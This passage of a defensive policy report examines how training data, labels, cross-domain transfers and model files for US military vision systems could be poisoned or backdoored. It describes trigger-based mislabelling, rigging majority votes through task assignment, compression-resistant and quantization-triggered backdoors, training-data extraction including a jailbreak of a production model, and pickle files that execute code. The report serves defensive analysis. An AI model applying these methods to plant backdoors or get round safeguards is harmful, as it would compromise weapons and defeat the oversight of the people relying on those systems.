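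These shares are far larger than 0.00025%, but the dataset was tiny. Even 40% of its training images comes to fewer than 600 pictures. Carlini and colleagues altered 1,000 pictures and Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, so the counts are much closer together than the percentages. Yet poisoning a few hundred pictures worked badly here. There may have been too few clean images to teach the detector what an unmarked tank looks like, or the problem may have been that the patch sat in a corner of the picture rather than on the vehicle. A test on a large military dataset could show which explanation is right, and Liezenga and colleagues argue that the field needs such datasets to judge the risk properly.

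Aerial radar images allow a different kind of attack, which alters the background and leaves the target unchanged. MSTAR, a public collection made by US defense laboratories, contains radar images of tanks, personnel carriers and other targets, with the vehicle always in the center. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), researchers gave each class of vehicle its own pattern of background noise. A classifier trained on these images scored 99.86% on test images with the same noise and 82.18% on the original ones. Altering a single feature produced a smaller gap, 99.3% against 92.68%.

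Every label in the radar experiment could stay correct, so a labeller looking at the vehicles would have had no reason to object. If the developer and the government testers draw on the same poisoned archive, the testers would see the 99.86% figure. The archive and the independent test dataset therefore need separate sources as well as separate custodians.

### What the Department stores and shares

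There seems to be no public inventory of the repositories that hold training images for US weapons. The best-known candidate is the image collection from Project Maven, which the Department of Defense began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced that it would take over Maven's labelled imagery and the related algorithms, testing and platform. It is unclear from public documents how many images the collection holds today or which weapon programs may copy from it.

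More is known about Advana, the Department's main data platform. It began as a tool for the comptroller's office, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), and it grew to take in data from more than 400 business systems. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), the Deputy Secretary ordered it split into three programs:

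- the War Data Platform, which is to give software across the Department, including AI agents, standard access to data
- Advana for Financial Management, which supports the Department's attempt to pass a financial audit
- a team that moves the remaining applications to the new platform or closes them

The Deputy Secretary wants the War Data Platform to serve warfighting and intelligence as well as administration, but the memo gives priority to financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data. Infrared pictures of tanks may be added later or stay in the intelligence agencies' own systems.

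Pressure to share data has grown in the meantime. The Department issued an AI strategy on the same day as the Advana memo, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the strategy's data-access rules as aggressive mandates. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth, in a speech that week, promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" and mentioned barriers to data.

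According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the platform, was drawing on 800 data sources and reaching about 3 million users by October. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, described the order from his superiors as "you are going to share your data, you're going to expose your data". Newsroom America reported that the Department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

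In an audit, the DoW Inspector General (2026) found that the office had connected 78 of 387 non-financial source systems to Advana without first making a data-sharing agreement. The office had also given 26 of 29 privileged users their access without accurate and complete request forms, and it lacked an effective process for monitoring who used the platform.

MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* adds that the office lacked adequate checks that incoming data was accurate and complete, and did not tell the owners of source systems when a transfer went wrong. The office rejected 10 of the auditors' 12 recommendations. It disagreed that the 78 systems needed agreements at once and plans to use fewer of them.

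In September 2026, the Department of War announced that outside examiners had given the War Data Platform a clean opinion for November 2025 to June 2026. This is consistent with the Inspector General's audit, because the examiners reviewed controls over financial reporting, while the audit covered connections to non-financial systems. Neither review examined training images. The audit is still a warning for anyone planning to store them on such a platform, because the weaknesses it found would help an attacker insert altered images.

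### From one dataset to many weapons

Suppose an attacker places 250 altered pictures in a shared archive of 200,000. The drone's developer copies the archive in January, the seeker's developer copies it in March, and a third company uses it to train a general infrared model that other programs adopt. All three receive the altered pictures, even if their own security is excellent. The pictures may not work in every model, since the companies may train differently and a seeker views its target from other angles, but one break-in gives the attacker several chances.

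Developers often take only part of an archive, which can weaken the attack or preserve it. A random tenth of the archive would contain about 25 of the 250 altered pictures, perhaps too few to matter. A developer who selects every picture of a tank would get all 250 in a much smaller set. Carlini and colleagues observed that people rarely downloaded the largest web datasets whole and mostly used smaller subsets. Altered pictures can therefore end up in a dataset with a different name that nobody attacked directly.

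Repairing the archive doesn't fix models already trained on it. Once someone finds the poisoned pictures, the Department needs to know which weapons carry a model trained on the poisoned version, including models that started from another company's infrared model. Without such records, it would have to suspect every model trained from the archive since the attack.

Theft of training data is also a danger. The National Academies committee points out that an adversary who reads the data without changing it can use it to work out how to fool the finished model. A thief who copies an archive shared by 20 programs can use it to study all 20 weapons.

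Keeping a separate collection for each program also has weaknesses. Small collections get less scrutiny, and a small program may have no one who can recognize a poisoned picture. With a shared archive, the Department can pay for one thorough inspection that benefits every program. Specialists can compare new uploads with old pictures of the same vehicle, and a developer who notices something odd can warn all the others.

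They can also scan the whole archive for pasted patches with a tool like the one Liezenga and colleagues built. Given one poisoned and one clean picture from their vehicle dataset, the tool would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. But half of the pictures in their test were poisoned, and almost none would be in a real archive. If a scanner wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures, reviewers of the 200,000-picture archive would have to sort through about 10,000 false alarms to find at most 250 poisoned pictures. One central team could do this, but each program could hardly do it on its own.

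### Hashes, provenance records and access logs

In May 2025, the National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* together with other US agencies and partners from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend that organizations record where their data came from, check that it has not changed in storage or transit, sign each approved revision, and limit who has access. These are recommendations, and a weapon program has to follow them only if its contract or another rule requires it. The measures catch different attacks:

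| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash of each file | Any change after someone computed the hash | Pictures altered before that; hashes that an attacker replaced along with the files |
| Digital signature on each dataset version | Files or hashes replaced by someone without the signing key | Bad data that an authorized person signed |
| Provenance record | Pictures of unknown or unexpected origin; models trained from a bad version | False entries; true entries for a scene that an enemy staged |
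| Access log | Unusual accounts, times or volumes of change | Small changes by someone whose job is to edit the data; entries that an administrator deleted |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same fingerprint. Hashes almost fully protect against the swap described earlier, in which someone replaces a picture after it has been labelled, provided that the repository computes them at labelling and the developer checks them before training.

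People often don't check downloaded training data against its published hashes. Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the download tools for two older face datasets ignored the hashes supplied with them. A later dataset had hashes for the web addresses and captions but not for the pictures, so a swapped picture would have passed the check. After the researchers warned the owners of ten datasets, six adopted the recommended checks.

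A hash also changes when a repository makes a harmless edit, such as resizing a picture or saving it in a new format. One remedy is a perceptual hash, which stays roughly the same when a picture still looks the same, but an attacker can alter a picture without disturbing its perceptual hash.

Comparing the content of images also produces many harmless differences. When Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of poisoning in LAION-400M, they counted about 183 million images that had noticeably changed since the dataset's release. They checked a sample of the websites involved and found nothing malicious. A military archive can avoid most of these differences by keeping the original files unchanged and storing resized versions separately, each with a record of its source file.

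A provenance record would list, for each infrared picture, the aircraft and sensor, the date and place, the unit that uploaded it, and everyone who has edited or labelled it since. If investigators learn that an account was compromised in May, they can pull every picture that the account uploaded, edited or labelled. Carrying the record forward to each training run also lets them identify which weapons need repair. But the record is only as reliable as the people and machines that write its entries, and a bribed labeller's false label would still have a valid entry.

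Access logs help only if somebody reads them, and Advana had no effective process for reviewing them when the Inspector General examined it. A log would probably expose an outsider who replaced thousands of files overnight, but an editor who altered five pictures each workday as part of a normal workload would reach 250 in ten weeks, and the log entries would all look alike.

The National Academies committee goes further and recommends zero trust, in which every user and program must prove its identity and permission for each request, wherever it sits on the network. It also recommends keeping training and test data on separate networks from operational systems. The committee believes zero trust, properly applied, would cover much or even all of an AI system's attack surface.

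The committee seems too optimistic about zero trust as a defense against poisoning. Zero trust would stop a stranger from editing the archive and limit what a stolen account could reach, which are probably the easiest routes for an attacker. It would not stop an authorized editor with bad intentions. It also would not stop an enemy who parks a marked vehicle in front of the camera, because the picture would come from a genuine sensor and an authorized crew would upload it. The committee acknowledges that some data collection lies outside the zero-trust boundary and that retraining on operational data lets in material an adversary has shaped.

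## Data-labelling contractors

The people who label the drone's images have permission to change the dataset. An attacker who recruits some of them, or takes over their labelling software, can get tanks labelled as trucks without touching the archive, so the hashes of the images would still match. The attacker needs images that already show the trigger, but the trigger can be something ordinary, such as a certain kind of camouflage net.

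### From instructions to a delivered file

*xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) is one of the fullest public accounts of defense labelling. Their team came from a Pentagon technology office, the satellite company DigitalGlobe and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), and built a public dataset of satellite images with about 1 million labelled objects. NGA's practice has probably changed since then, but most labelling projects still have the same parts.

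The team began with a list of 60 classes, most grouped under a broader parent class, such as "cargo truck" under "truck". Labellers had instructions to draw a tight box around each object, skip anything less than about 20% visible, and use the parent class when they were unsure. Rules like these affect what a model learns. For example, if the drone's labellers skip half-hidden tanks, the model will probably be bad at finding tanks under trees.

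The labellers trained online and in person, then worked at a single facility and could message the dataset team with questions. They opened the images in QGIS, a free mapping program, one square kilometer at a time. Each labeller handled one general category, so the same person labelled all the trucks in a square.

The labels went through three rounds of review. Labellers took turns checking each other's work, and supervisors looked for duplicates, invalid labels and unlabelled objects. Experts then labelled six squares from each batch. A batch passed if at least 75% of the labellers' boxes matched an expert's box and the labellers had found at least 95% of the experts' objects. There were four batches, so the experts compared about 24 squares out of more than 1,400, or under 2%. That comparison would usually have missed a labeller who mislabelled trucks in a single square.

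The customer typically receives the images with a file that lists, for each object, the image's name, the corners of its bounding box and its class number. A separate file gives the name for each class number. Anyone who can edit these files can change labels without opening an image.

### From anonymous crowds to cleared staff

Early in Project Maven, Google used crowd workers, who sign up online for small paid tasks. According to emails obtained by The Intercept (2019), Google sent CrowdFlower images and labelling instructions in October 2017, and engineers improved the instructions over the following month. An account executive at the company, by then renamed Figure Eight, said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military.

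The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States. It is unclear where Maven's image labellers lived, so Russian involvement is possible but unproven. Hiding the customer's identity makes a military task harder for an enemy to find, but a labeller who doesn't know the task's purpose is also less likely to notice a suspicious instruction.

NGA now has a dedicated data-labelling contract, Sequoia, which supports Maven among other programs. When it asked for bids, NGA (2024) set a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years. It awarded the contract in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020, for a three-year base period and one four-year option, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). The company's partners include BAE Systems, the satellite-imagery company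 Vantor and Whiteboard Federal. NGA officials consider Sequoia the US government's largest AI labelling project so far, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*.

NGA can order at most $708 million under the contract, and there seems to be no public figure for how much it has ordered. If the base period began with the award, it will end around September 2028. Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026), published on 30 October, mentions the contract as a milestone in Enabled Intelligence's growth and puts the company's Virginia workforce at 150. Nothing public suggests that NGA has cancelled the contract.

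Enabled Intelligence's labellers are US-based, full-time and vetted, and some are veterans, according to its business partner Seekr (2026), an AI company. Many work on classified data and hold security clearances. They are a large improvement on an anonymous crowd, because an enemy can't simply sign up, and the staff know enough about tanks to question a strange instruction. NGA posted the full request for bids on a classified site, so outsiders can't tell how many people must agree on a label or how NGA checks the results.

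### Four ways in

A dishonest labeller has a genuine account and knows the rules, and a deliberate false label looks just like a mistake. But labellers can usually affect only the images that the software assigns to them. A security clearance makes this attack less likely, although clearance investigators check a person's background and never see the labels.

An outsider with a stolen account can do the same damage without the owner suspecting. Logging in from an unusual place or working at an unusual speed may reveal the intruder. In a secure facility, the intruder would also have to get into the building or its closed network. On an open crowd platform, one person may be able to register several accounts, which is easier than stealing them.

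An attacker who alters the instructions or class definitions can get honest labellers to mislabel the data. For example, the attacker could add a picture of a tank under the chosen net to the instructions, with the caption "covered cargo truck". Careful labellers would then all give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would look like a sign of high quality. The best defense is for someone who knows the vehicles to approve every change to the instructions, and for the labelling software to accept only signed versions.

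An attacker can do the most damage by taking over the labelling platform. Someone with administrator control can change labels after the labellers finish, choose who gets which image and edit the logs. A separate copy of each labeller's original answers, kept where the platform's administrators can't change it, would let the customer detect changed labels.

### Three labellers and a majority vote

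Many projects have several people label the same image and keep the majority's answer. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, mention a set of disaster images that required at least three labellers per image. Suppose a share p of all labellers collude. With three labellers per image, the false label wins if two or three of them are colluders:

P(false label wins) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

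- p = 0.1: 0.030 − 0.002 = 2.8%
- p = 0.2: 0.120 − 0.016 = 10.4%

The formula assumes that the software picks each labeller at random from a large pool, that colluders recognize the target images and all give the same false label, that honest labellers never make a mistake, and that nobody reviews the result.

Under these assumptions, voting defends well against a small conspiracy. An attacker who controlled a tenth of the labellers would need about 8,900 images of tanks under the chosen net to expect 250 false labels, the number of poisoned documents that sufficed in the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues. The other 8,650 images would be labelled correctly and would train the model to recognize tanks under that net.

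Honest mistakes weaken the defense. If honest labellers independently give the same false label 10% of the time, the chance that any one labeller gives it rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Putting 0.19 into the formula gives 9.5% instead of 2.8%. Tanks under nets are hard to recognize, so such mistakes are likely on the images the attacker cares about.

The calculation no longer holds if an attacker controls task assignment. If the software chose three people at random for each image in a firm with 150 labellers, two colluders would be assigned the same image only about once in 3,700 images. An attacker who controls the assignments can send both of them every image of a tank under the chosen net, so the false label always wins the vote. A dishonest supervisor could do this, as could someone who has taken over the platform. Even ordinary labellers could achieve nearly the same result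 if the software lets them skip images until they find the ones they want.

Lam and colleagues used one labeller per category, which would make this easier still. A dishonest labeller assigned to military vehicles would see every tank in a square, and no other labeller would vote on them.

### Gold-standard items and reviewers

Labelling firms also use gold-standard items, which are images with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. Hive, a labelling company, gives labellers an entry test and then dismisses those who do badly on gold-standard items, according to *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), whose researchers hired it. In *PanorAMS* (2022), a project to label city images, one image in every batch of five was a gold-standard item, and the software rejected work that scored below a minimum.

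If one image in five has a known answer, a labeller who mislabels ten images at random has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding all the known ones. The check works well against people who guess or sabotage at random, but not against someone who mislabels only tanks under a certain net, unless the known images include such tanks. Hive's known images are usually clear-cut cases, so they are unlikely to include them. A weapon program could have its own experts prepare known images of rare and disguised vehicles, and replace them often enough that labellers don't learn to recognize them. Someone who controls the platform could still look up which images have known answers.

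Labels can still contain many errors after a reviewer has checked them. Manzini and colleagues studied 74,128 building-damage labels, which volunteers, nearly all of them school students, had assigned after natural disasters. One reviewer checked each label, then a committee checked it again and changed 6.85% of the labels for drone images and 20.86% of those for satellite images that had passed the first review. Cleared analysts labelling vehicles would probably do better, since damage is harder to judge and the students had little experience.

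Even a low error rate can hide deliberate mislabelling. Enabled Intelligence claims about 95% accuracy. At that rate, an archive of 200,000 labels would contain 10,000 accidental errors, and adding 250 deliberate ones would lower its accuracy only to about 94.9%. A customer who checked only overall accuracy would see nothing unusual. Checking accuracy separately for each kind of vehicle and each labeller would be more useful, because deliberate errors would probably cluster.

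### Security failures at Scale AI and Mercor

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest labelling companies, had left training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some of the files could also be edited. If labelling instructions were among the editable files, an outsider could have changed them without stealing an account. Scale AI also does defense work, but the customers named were commercial, and there is no public evidence that the lapse exposed defense files or that anyone altered labels.

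The break-in at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, was more serious. Attackers had put malware into certain versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that the malware gave an intruder access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March 2026, and that the intruder downloaded personal data. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, but given its dates, the intruder may have had access for most of a week.

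Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that Meta had paused its work with the company. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that the breach also exposed AI companies' training methods. Mercor's notice to the affected experts mentions neither this exposure nor its customers. No public evidence links the breach to defense work.

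Both cases involved exposed or stolen data, and neither is known to have involved poisoning. But the Mercor intruder got in through a tool that another organization maintained, and a labelling platform for weapons data could have the same weakness. A closed network would make it harder for malware to send data out, but malware that arrived in an approved software update could still change labels. The contract and the law determine whether government testers may look for such malware on a contractor's computers.

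### Labels made by other models

When NGA asked for bids on Sequoia, it expected the winner to label data by "manual inputs", according to Defense Daily's *NGA Releases RFP For $708 Million Data Labeling Effort*. Enabled Intelligence has since begun to automate labelling. ExecutiveBiz's *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* reported that in August 2026 the company made Seekr a subcontractor across its national security work, including NGA programs. Seekr is to supply AI agents that speed up labelling and quality checks, but it is unclear whether the agents will handle Sequoia's images.

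Seekr's *Explainability Starts at the Label* (2026) concedes that automatic labelling has usually been poor on rare cases and has left no record of why an item got its label. The company says its agents record the reasons for each decision, prioritise ambiguous cases for human review and leave the final decision to analysts. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the division of labour makes sense because people can spend their time on the difficult images.

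Automation also makes the drone's model depend on a second model, with its own training data, supplier and updates. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in the labelling model, it could label every tank under the chosen net as a truck, even if everyone at the labelling firm is honest. Voting wouldn't help if the three votes came from copies of the same model, because all three would make the same error. And if government testers used that model to label their independent test dataset, they would score the drone's mistake as correct.

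Having people review ambiguous cases may not catch the backdoor either, since a model with a backdoor can be very confident in its false answer. The firm could also have people check a random sample of the confident labels. If 250 of an archive's 200,000 labels were false, analysts who checked 5% of the archive would look at 10,000 images and could expect to see about 12 of the false ones. They would then have to notice that those 12 tanks were all under the same kind of net.

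## Moving training data and models between unclassified and classified networks

After the labelling firm delivers its files, the drone's developer may need to move them to a network with a different classification. The US military keeps separate networks for unclassified, secret and top-secret data. Files normally move between them through a cross-domain solution, a controlled device or service that inspects them on the way. Its filters check for malware and leaked secrets, but they cannot check whether a picture labelled "truck" shows a truck.

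### Why files move up and down

Public photographs, commercial satellite pictures and the general image model that the developer builds on start on unclassified networks. A contractor may also build a whole dataset in an unclassified office. If the infrared video from real missions is secret, for example because it would show an enemy how well the sensor works, the developer has to move everything else to the classified network that holds the video.

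The Pentagon also moves commercial language models onto classified networks. In May 2026, it announced agreements to put seven companies' products on these networks (The Straits Times, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*, 2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Oracle became the eighth later that day. The Pentagon is also replacing Anthropic's models on classified systems with other companies' models after a dispute over contract terms. By September, about 90% of the replacement work was complete, an official told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

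Mission video may have to move from a classified network to an unclassified one so that people without clearances can label it. A retrained model may also have to move down if the drone, or an ally who flies it, operates at a lower classification than the training computers.

Some files have to move between networks only because someone misclassified them. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained in a memo of 5 October 2026 that bad classification procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes". He ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools, with a limited version due within 180 days.

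### An image's path through the filters

Military imagery often comes in a container format called NITF. One NITF file can hold several images, text notes and graphics, with classification details for the file and for each part, as Gastonguay-Goddard (2020), in *Suggested Updates to the National Imagery Transmission Format (NITF) Specification*, explains. A filter has to deal with every part. Designs differ, but an infrared picture on its way up might go through these steps:

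1. **Format check.** The filter confirms that the file is of a permitted type and that its sizes, fields and classification markings obey the rules.
2. **Parsing and rebuilding.** The filter reads out the pixels and permitted fields, then writes them into a new file. Anything it did not recognize, such as code attached to the end of the picture, stays behind.
3. **Malware scan.** Scanners compare the file with known malicious software and may open it in an isolated computer to see what happens.
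4. **Human review.** A person may look at the picture, especially on the way down, when the main worry is a leaked secret. At five seconds each, 200,000 pictures would take one reviewer about 278 hours, so large datasets invite sampling.
5. **One-way transfer.** The sending side ends its network connection and passes only the data across a link that carries nothing back. The receiving side starts a new connection.
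6. **Logging.** The system records who sent what, when, and which checks it passed.

Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, a vendor's guide, says developers must build each transfer and filtering function independently so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. It also says no data may bypass the checks.

People can also carry data between networks on a drive, which Bachicha, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, counts as a form of cross-domain transfer. Under an internal National Security Agency policy (NSA, 2019), staff may use each magnetic or solid-state drive for only one transfer between classification levels.

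Because rebuilding changes the file, the developer can no longer check it against the hash the repository computed at labelling. The filter could record the hashes of the original and rebuilt files in a signed log entry. Alternatively, the repository could hash the pixel values instead of the file, which works if the filter copies them exactly.

### Raise the Bar

The NSA sets the security requirements for cross-domain solutions under a strategy called Raise the Bar. According to the NSA's public web page *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the strategy covers their design, development, assessment and use. It applies to every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and to those sold abroad. The NSA keeps the detailed standards, including those for filtering, on government networks that outsiders can't access.

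According to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a briefing by a Defense Department official (Adam, 2024), the NSA updates the requirements every year. In a full laboratory assessment, testers examine every feature of a product, including those the customer doesn't plan to use. Later tests cover changes, repairs and the site where the system runs. Building a new product takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so programs usually buy or modify an existing one.

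Adam says the filters are meant to remove malicious content and reduce data spills, which are accidental releases of sensitive information. Poisoned training data fits neither category, and it can pass a filter that checks only whether the data is valid. For example, if a label file uses class numbers from 1 to 60, where 12 means tank and 13 means truck, the filter can reject class 75 or a box that extends past the edge of the picture. But a row is still valid if a labeller has changed a 12 to a 13, and so is a picture of a tank with a painted mark on its side.

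A program could add a check for such errors to the filter, such as a second vehicle detector that flags labels that differ from its own. Some newer products are modular enough to make this plausible. For example, the Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) advertises X-ARBITOR, which lets users configure inspection and sanitization. But somebody could poison the second detector too, and the filter has to be especially trustworthy. It would be safer to hold new datasets in a quarantine area on the classified side and check them there.

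### What re-encoding destroys

Filters can sometimes remove changes hidden in the pixels themselves. When software saves a picture as a JPEG, it describes each small block by the strengths of a set of wave patterns and rounds each strength to a multiple of some step q:

c′ = q × round(c / q)

With q = 10, a strength of 52 rounds to 50. If an attacker raises it to 54, the change disappears because 54 also rounds to 50, but a painted mark that raises it to 172 remains after rounding to 170. Rounding can also enlarge a small change, since raising the strength from 54 to 56 raises the saved value from 50 to 60.

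Compression can work well against subtle data poisoning. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) tested it against twelve methods of slightly altering training pictures so that a model trained on them performs badly. Simple compression restored accuracy on a standard set of small photographs to about 82% on average. Those attacks aim to ruin general accuracy, though, and don't plant a backdoor.

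An attacker who expects images to be compressed can train a backdoor to withstand it. In *Compression-resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that compressing the trigger images cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate below 7%, while a backdoor trained to withstand compression still worked more than 97% of the time. Their attacker controlled the training process, whereas someone who only secretly adds images to an archive does not.

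Re-encoding is also different from rebuilding, which can copy every pixel value unchanged:

| Alteration | Rebuilding with identical pixels | Lossy re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Code attached to the image file | Removed | Removed |
| Message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixels | Survives | Usually destroyed |
| Faint pattern meant to spoil training | Survives | Often weakened |
| Painted mark or camouflage net | Survives | Survives |
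| False class number in the label file | Survives | Survives |

Vendors mostly advertise protection against hidden code and messages. In *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode*, OPSWAT claims that its product removes a hidden payload from an image that still displays normally. Glasswall's *steganography smudging the invisible ink* describes research into ways to disrupt hidden messages with as little damage to the picture as possible. Neither is evidence about poisoned training data, and no one seems to have published a test of an approved cross-domain filter on a poisoned military dataset.

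A filter can't remove a camouflage net from an image by compressing it more heavily, because the net covers as much of the picture as the tank beneath it, and compression strong enough to erase the net would erase the tank too. It would also remove the faint, distant targets that the drone most needs to learn to recognize.

### Model files

A filter can check even less in a model artifact. If a layer should contain 512 × 256 parameters, the filter can confirm that the file holds 131,072 numbers for it, all finite and in the expected format. It can also refuse file formats that allow executable code. But a backdoored layer also holds 131,072 ordinary numbers, and the filter has no rule for deciding whether a particular parameter should be 0.0132 or 0.0137.

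Rounding a model's parameters, the equivalent of re-encoding a picture, can trigger malicious behavior. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues built models that behaved maliciously only after someone stored their parameters with less precision. Such a model could behave well in tests on the unclassified network and become dangerous when the transfer filter rounds its parameters.

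The filter can usefully check the developer's digital signature, but a poisoned model that the developer signed in good faith would still pass.

### What a model can reveal about its training data

A model trained on secret images may carry some of them with it when it moves from a classified network to an unclassified one. An insider could arrange this deliberately. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that malicious training code can hide training data in the lowest bits of a model's parameters with little effect on accuracy. A model with 100 million parameters and 8 spare bits in each could hold 100 megabytes, enough for about 150 uncompressed infrared frames of 640 by 512 pixels at two bytes per pixel. Rounding the parameters would erase data hidden this way, but the paper also demonstrated methods that don't rely on the lowest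 bits.

Models also memorize data without anyone intending it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered a novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only about 4% of one from GPT-4.1. Both studies concern text that may appear many times online. Other research has found that models memorize repeated text far more readily, so a name that occurs in a single intelligence report should be harder to extract. Training for many passes on a small classified collection would narrow that difference.

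A vehicle detector outputs only boxes, labels and scores, which makes it much harder to extract a training image by querying it. But an enemy who captures the drone may have the model's parameters. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) recovered recognizable training images from parameters alone. The networks were small and had trained on only about 500 images, so the result is weak evidence about a detector trained on 200,000.

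Developers can limit memorization with differential privacy, which adds noise during training. In its simplest form, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, adding or removing one training picture can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7. The noise this requires usually reduces accuracy somewhat. It protects individual pictures but not what thousands of them have in common, such as the sensor's resolution, and an enemy could still learn from the model's list of class names which vehicles the US is looking for. The cautious course is to give a model the same classification as its most sensitive training data until someone has reviewed it for release.

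### Plans to train commercial models on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their generative models on classified data. At the time, these models could use classified material to answer questions but were not trained on it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would use a copy of a model in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials planned to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

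As of early October 2026, there was no public sign that training on classified data had begun. Vincent's September article describes military users trying government-tuned models on GenAI.mil, but that platform is unclassified, and the article does not specify what data the companies used to tune them. The eight companies' agreements cover using models on classified networks, which is a separate step from training them there.

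Training on classified data could embed surveillance reports or battlefield assessments in the models, according to the original report quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. In myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek report, Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, gives the example of a model that reveals an agent's name to military users who aren't cleared to know it. This is a warning rather than a measured result, but a cross-domain solution wouldn't filter out the name if the model and the user were on the same secret network, because the name would never pass through it.

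### Who owns the transfer system

The weapon program usually doesn't own the transfer system. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), which Adam still listed as the governing rule in 2024, requires a program to use a shared service if one meets its needs. The Defense Information Systems Agency and cloud companies under government contract run such services. The US Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025), a January memo, gives one agency sole responsibility for approving cloud-based transfer services and requires units to get a waiver to use any other.

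The program may own the cross-domain solution if it is built into the weapon. Adam mentions cross-domain solutions in aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and satellites, where they can pass commands and status messages between parts at different classification levels. Under the Department's policy, a cross-domain solution can have its own security authorization or be part of a larger system that an official has approved to operate. In either case, a Department-level risk committee or its delegate must also approve the flow of data between the networks.

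That approval covers particular data types, filters and flows. If the drone program has been sending images through a shared service and wants to start sending model artifacts, it may need a new review, during which the testers could ask what the filters check. The testers could also ask the service's owner to transfer a harmless test set with known false labels and painted marks, and then compare what arrives with what they sent. This would show the program which alterations its own checks on the classified side have to catch, without anyone having to attack the service.

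## Model files, registries and build pipelines

After training, the drone's vehicle finder is a set of files that engineers copy from one computer to another until a version reaches the aircraft. An attacker who can change or swap those files doesn't need to touch the training images or labels. Some file formats can run an attacker's code on the computer that opens them. The model's parameters can also encode a backdoor in any format, including those that rule out code, and a scan for malicious code won't find it.

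### What a model artifact contains

A model artifact is mostly parameters, stored in large tables of numbers. Each table has a name, a shape and a number format. The artifact must also describe the model's layout or come with code that builds it. Smaller files hold the class names, the settings for preparing each image and the confidence score below which the drone discards a box.

Small configuration files need as much protection as the large files that hold the model's parameters. If the drone discards boxes that score below 0.5, and the model gives distant tanks a score of about 0.6, an attacker can hide those tanks by raising the limit to 0.7, without changing the trained parameters.

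### Files that run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and many engineers use it because PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, saves models with it. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Most instructions do harmless things, such as creating a list and filling it with numbers. But one instruction can import almost any function available to Python, and another can call it with inputs stored in the file.

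Legitimate model files use these instructions to rebuild the model's layers. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can use them to call the function that runs operating-system commands. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model has processed any images, and it has the access rights of whoever opened the file. On a government test computer, those rights could include access to the independent test dataset.

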